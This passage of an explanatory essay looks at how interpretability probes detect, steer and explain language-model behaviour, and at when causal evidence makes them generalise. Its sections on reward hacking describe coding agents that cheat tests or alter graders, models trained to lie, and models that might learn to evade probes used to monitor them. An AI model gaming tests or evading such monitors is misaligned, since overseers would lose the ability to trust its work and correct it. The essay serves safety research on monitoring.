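The claim that a model has internalised a value needs evidence from interventions, because it is about why the model acts as it does. Many probes serve a more modest purpose, such as flagging cheating on coding tests or requests for help with cyber-attacks, and may be worth running even if no later layer uses the information they read.

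### Detecting, changing and explaining

People use probes to detect a behaviour, change it or explain it. A probe used for detection has to predict the behaviour in the conditions where it will run, without too many false alarms. A probe used to change the behaviour can be a poor detector, but pushing activations along its direction must have the intended effect and leave other abilities intact. Explaining the behaviour is the most demanding use, because the model must ordinarily use the variable the probe reads, and the probe's label must describe that variable correctly.

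Success at one of these uses is a poor guide to the others. The direction that Galeone and colleagues used to produce refusals in Gemma only weakly detected invented entities. They found another direction that could both detect and change a different behaviour. Gemma always wrapped data in code fences, the marks that display text as code, and a direction computed from the model's output weights separated fenced answers from unfenced ones. Adding this direction at only 0.6 percent of the activation's length removed the fences from every answer. But the direction explains little, because it tracks the output by construction, like the margin between YES and NO in the logic problems.

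*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured detection and causal effect separately in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and Munigety found sparse autoencoder features that responded when a particular name was the right answer. After Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still had an AUROC of 1.00, though this test was easy because the negative examples didn't contain the name at all. The features also responded almost as strongly as before, but they lost about half of their causal effect. Ablating a feature now reduced the right name's lead over the other name by 0.42 points on average, compared with 0.89 before.

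Layers can differ in the same way. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, a 2025 study, probes at two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 75 percent of the time at one layer and 58.3 percent at the other.

### How a detector loses its link to the behaviour

Suppose a coding agent often cheats by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task, mainly when it can see the tests. Seeing them also leaves a trace in its activations that no later layer uses. A probe trained to detect cheating learns to read this trace, so it flags every run in which the tests are visible, which is half of all runs.

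| Context | Runs with cheating, tests visible | Runs with cheating, tests hidden | Flagged runs that contain cheating | Cheating runs that the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90% | 2% | 90% | 98% |
| A new prompt forbids cheating | 10% | 2% | 10% | 83% |
| The agent learns to alter the grader | 90% | 40% | 90% | 69% |

Probing the by-product works well in the first context because visible tests and cheating nearly always occur together. In the second, most of the probe's alarms are false. In the third, the probe misses a new way of cheating that doesn't depend on seeing the tests.

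A probe that read a cause of the cheating could fail in the same way. If later layers did use the trace, it would be a causal variable, but a new prompt could still override it. A probe that read a by-product of the agent's final decision to cheat might be more reliable, because the by-product would track that decision whatever led to it. A probe's reliability therefore depends on where its variable lies on the path to the behaviour and which parts of that path a new context changes.

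*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. A doctor can predict the disease from its causes or its symptoms. If one symptom looks different in patients with another skin tone, a predictor that relies on it may fail in a new population. A predictor that uses only the causes avoids that problem, but adding a symptom that looks the same in both populations could make it more accurate.

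### Predicting a model's mistakes from its mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables more reliably predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly, including on inputs unlike those used to build the predictor. They proposed two methods, which both start by using DAS to find the subspace that carries a variable the model uses to solve the task.

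The first method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to check whether the model reached its answer in the usual way. It takes the new question's component in the subspace and inserts it into runs on several other questions that the model answers correctly. The new answer's score is the share of those runs in which the output becomes what the inserted variable predicts.

In one of the tasks, PriceTag, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Suppose a new question gives the prices in lira instead of dollars. If the inserted component produces the predicted answer in nine out of ten dollar questions, the score is 0.9, and the model has probably handled the lira question the same way it handles the dollar questions. A low score suggests that the model's answer depended on something outside the usual mechanism.

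The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier on the subspace to read the variable's value, such as whether the first or second name in a sentence is the right one. The score is the classifier's confidence in its top choice. If an activation falls between the usual values, the model may not have computed the variable properly. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

The main baselines were the probability the model assigned to its own answer and an ordinary linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on right and wrong answers. Besides PriceTag, the tasks were completing a sentence with the recipient's name (IOI), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). Huang and colleagues tested two changes to the inputs for each task. The table shows the AUROC on familiar inputs, then the AUROC after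 one of those changes.

| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.888 → 0.777 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.804 → 0.611 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 | 0.603 → 0.652 |
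| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.798 → 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 | 0.774 → 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation did best under eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The table's scores for PriceTag and UnlearnHP come from a version that extracts the answer from the model's text. A version that used only the first few tokens scored 0.624 on PriceTag and 0.655 on UnlearnHP, no better than the baselines, so the method can depend on knowing in advance what an answer looks like.

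Value probing was much less impressive. Its AUROC averaged about 0.75 across the ten changes, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary probe. But on RAVEL it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe.

The most useful result for probes comes from a simpler comparison, in which the researchers trained ordinary probes on both the causal variables and the last token, so that only the location differed. On RAVEL, both probes scored 0.895 on familiar inputs. When the language changed, the probe on the causal variables scored 0.910 and the one on the last token scored 0.808. On IOI, the probe on the causal variables scored about 0.2 higher under both changes. The two probes scored almost the same on MMLU and UnlearnHP, probably because the last token already held the causal variable. On RAVEL, then, a researcher could have used the causal evidence to choose the more reliable probe, even though both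 were equally accurate on familiar inputs.

This is good evidence that causal information can help, but it applies to a limited range of cases. Counterfactual simulation requires a hypothesis about how the model solves the task and another run of the model for every inserted sample. On MMLU, where the researchers knew little more than that the questions were multiple choice, the method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence on familiar inputs. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model decides to deceive or cheat. The researchers also found that some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, most likely because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

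### Probes for reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this while the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such probes succeed.

The researchers tested three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They counted reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as reward hacking, along with more blatant cheating. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when rates are this high, because a detector that flagged every run could be right up to 96 percent of the time.

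Goodfire found the signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. Both claims matter for monitoring, because long agent runs look little like simple code examples, and a probe has to add to what a text monitor finds.

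To learn what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computers that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These examples suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure, not just some quirk of code. But a model reading about cheating isn't itself cheating, so an agent might also set off the probe by noticing a broken test and honestly reporting it. Probes that rely on textual evidence raise the same worry.

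The texts also can't show whether the signal causes the behaviour. Testing that would take an intervention such as ablation. Goodfire describes the signal as one that "accompanies" reward hacking, which is enough for detection. For the uses Goodfire proposes, including pausing suspicious runs and finding broken training tasks, the false-alarm rate matters more than whether the signal is causal.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, also look for reward hacking in a fine-tuned model's activations as it writes. But *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a probe contributes little when a program can find the hack in the output. In the post's experiment, reinforcement learning mostly produced lazy, obvious hacks and almost never the hidden ones that would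 make a probe worthwhile.

### Is accuracy under realistic conditions enough?

Google's misuse probes, for example, don't need causal evidence to be useful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. These probes detect a property of the user's request, so they can do their job whether or not Gemini uses what they read. The researchers judged them by their errors on test sets that all differed from the training data.

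Those tests exposed a serious failure on long prompts. Suppose a probe averages its readout over all tokens, and 20 tokens describing an attack each have a readout of 5 while the rest have 0. The average is 1 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.01 in a 10,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues found this problem and reduced it by using the highest readouts instead of an average, without any causal test of the model. Jailbreaks and attackers who adapt to the probe remain a problem.

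Evidence from outside language models also favours judging detectors by accuracy. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors on 16 tasks from areas such as health and employment. In every task, predictors that used all available features were more accurate than those that used only causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal features related differently to the outcome in different domains, while some non-causal features stayed stable. That weakens the result as a test of causal theory, but it is also a reason not to expect a variable to be reliable just because it is causal.

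A signal that the model doesn't use can be especially valuable. Goodfire found signs of false statements in a model's activations, which the model didn't seem to use properly, and used probes that read these signs to train the model to hallucinate less. It ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model, because the model being trained might otherwise have learned to evade them, breaking the link between the signal and false statements.

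The argument for causal evidence is that researchers can test only the changes they think of. Lie probes that did well on prompted lies were much less accurate on models trained to lie, and researchers could not have predicted this from the original scores. If researchers know how the variable a probe reads leads to the behaviour, they can work out which changes would break that link before they see the probe fail. Huang and colleagues' results show that such knowledge can be useful.

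We can sometimes predict when a detector will fail without causal evidence. For example, the long-prompt failure came from how the probe averaged its readouts. Causal findings also may not hold in a new context. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features lost half their effect.

A detector therefore needs less causal evidence if its users can get labelled examples from the conditions where it will run. Even a few examples may be enough to choose between two probes. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the number needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates, so halving the difference doubles the number. Google can collect new misuse attempts and retest its probes on them. A developer looking for a hidden goal that the model has never acted on has no such examples, and accuracy on other kinds of deception is weak evidence that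 the probe would find the goal.
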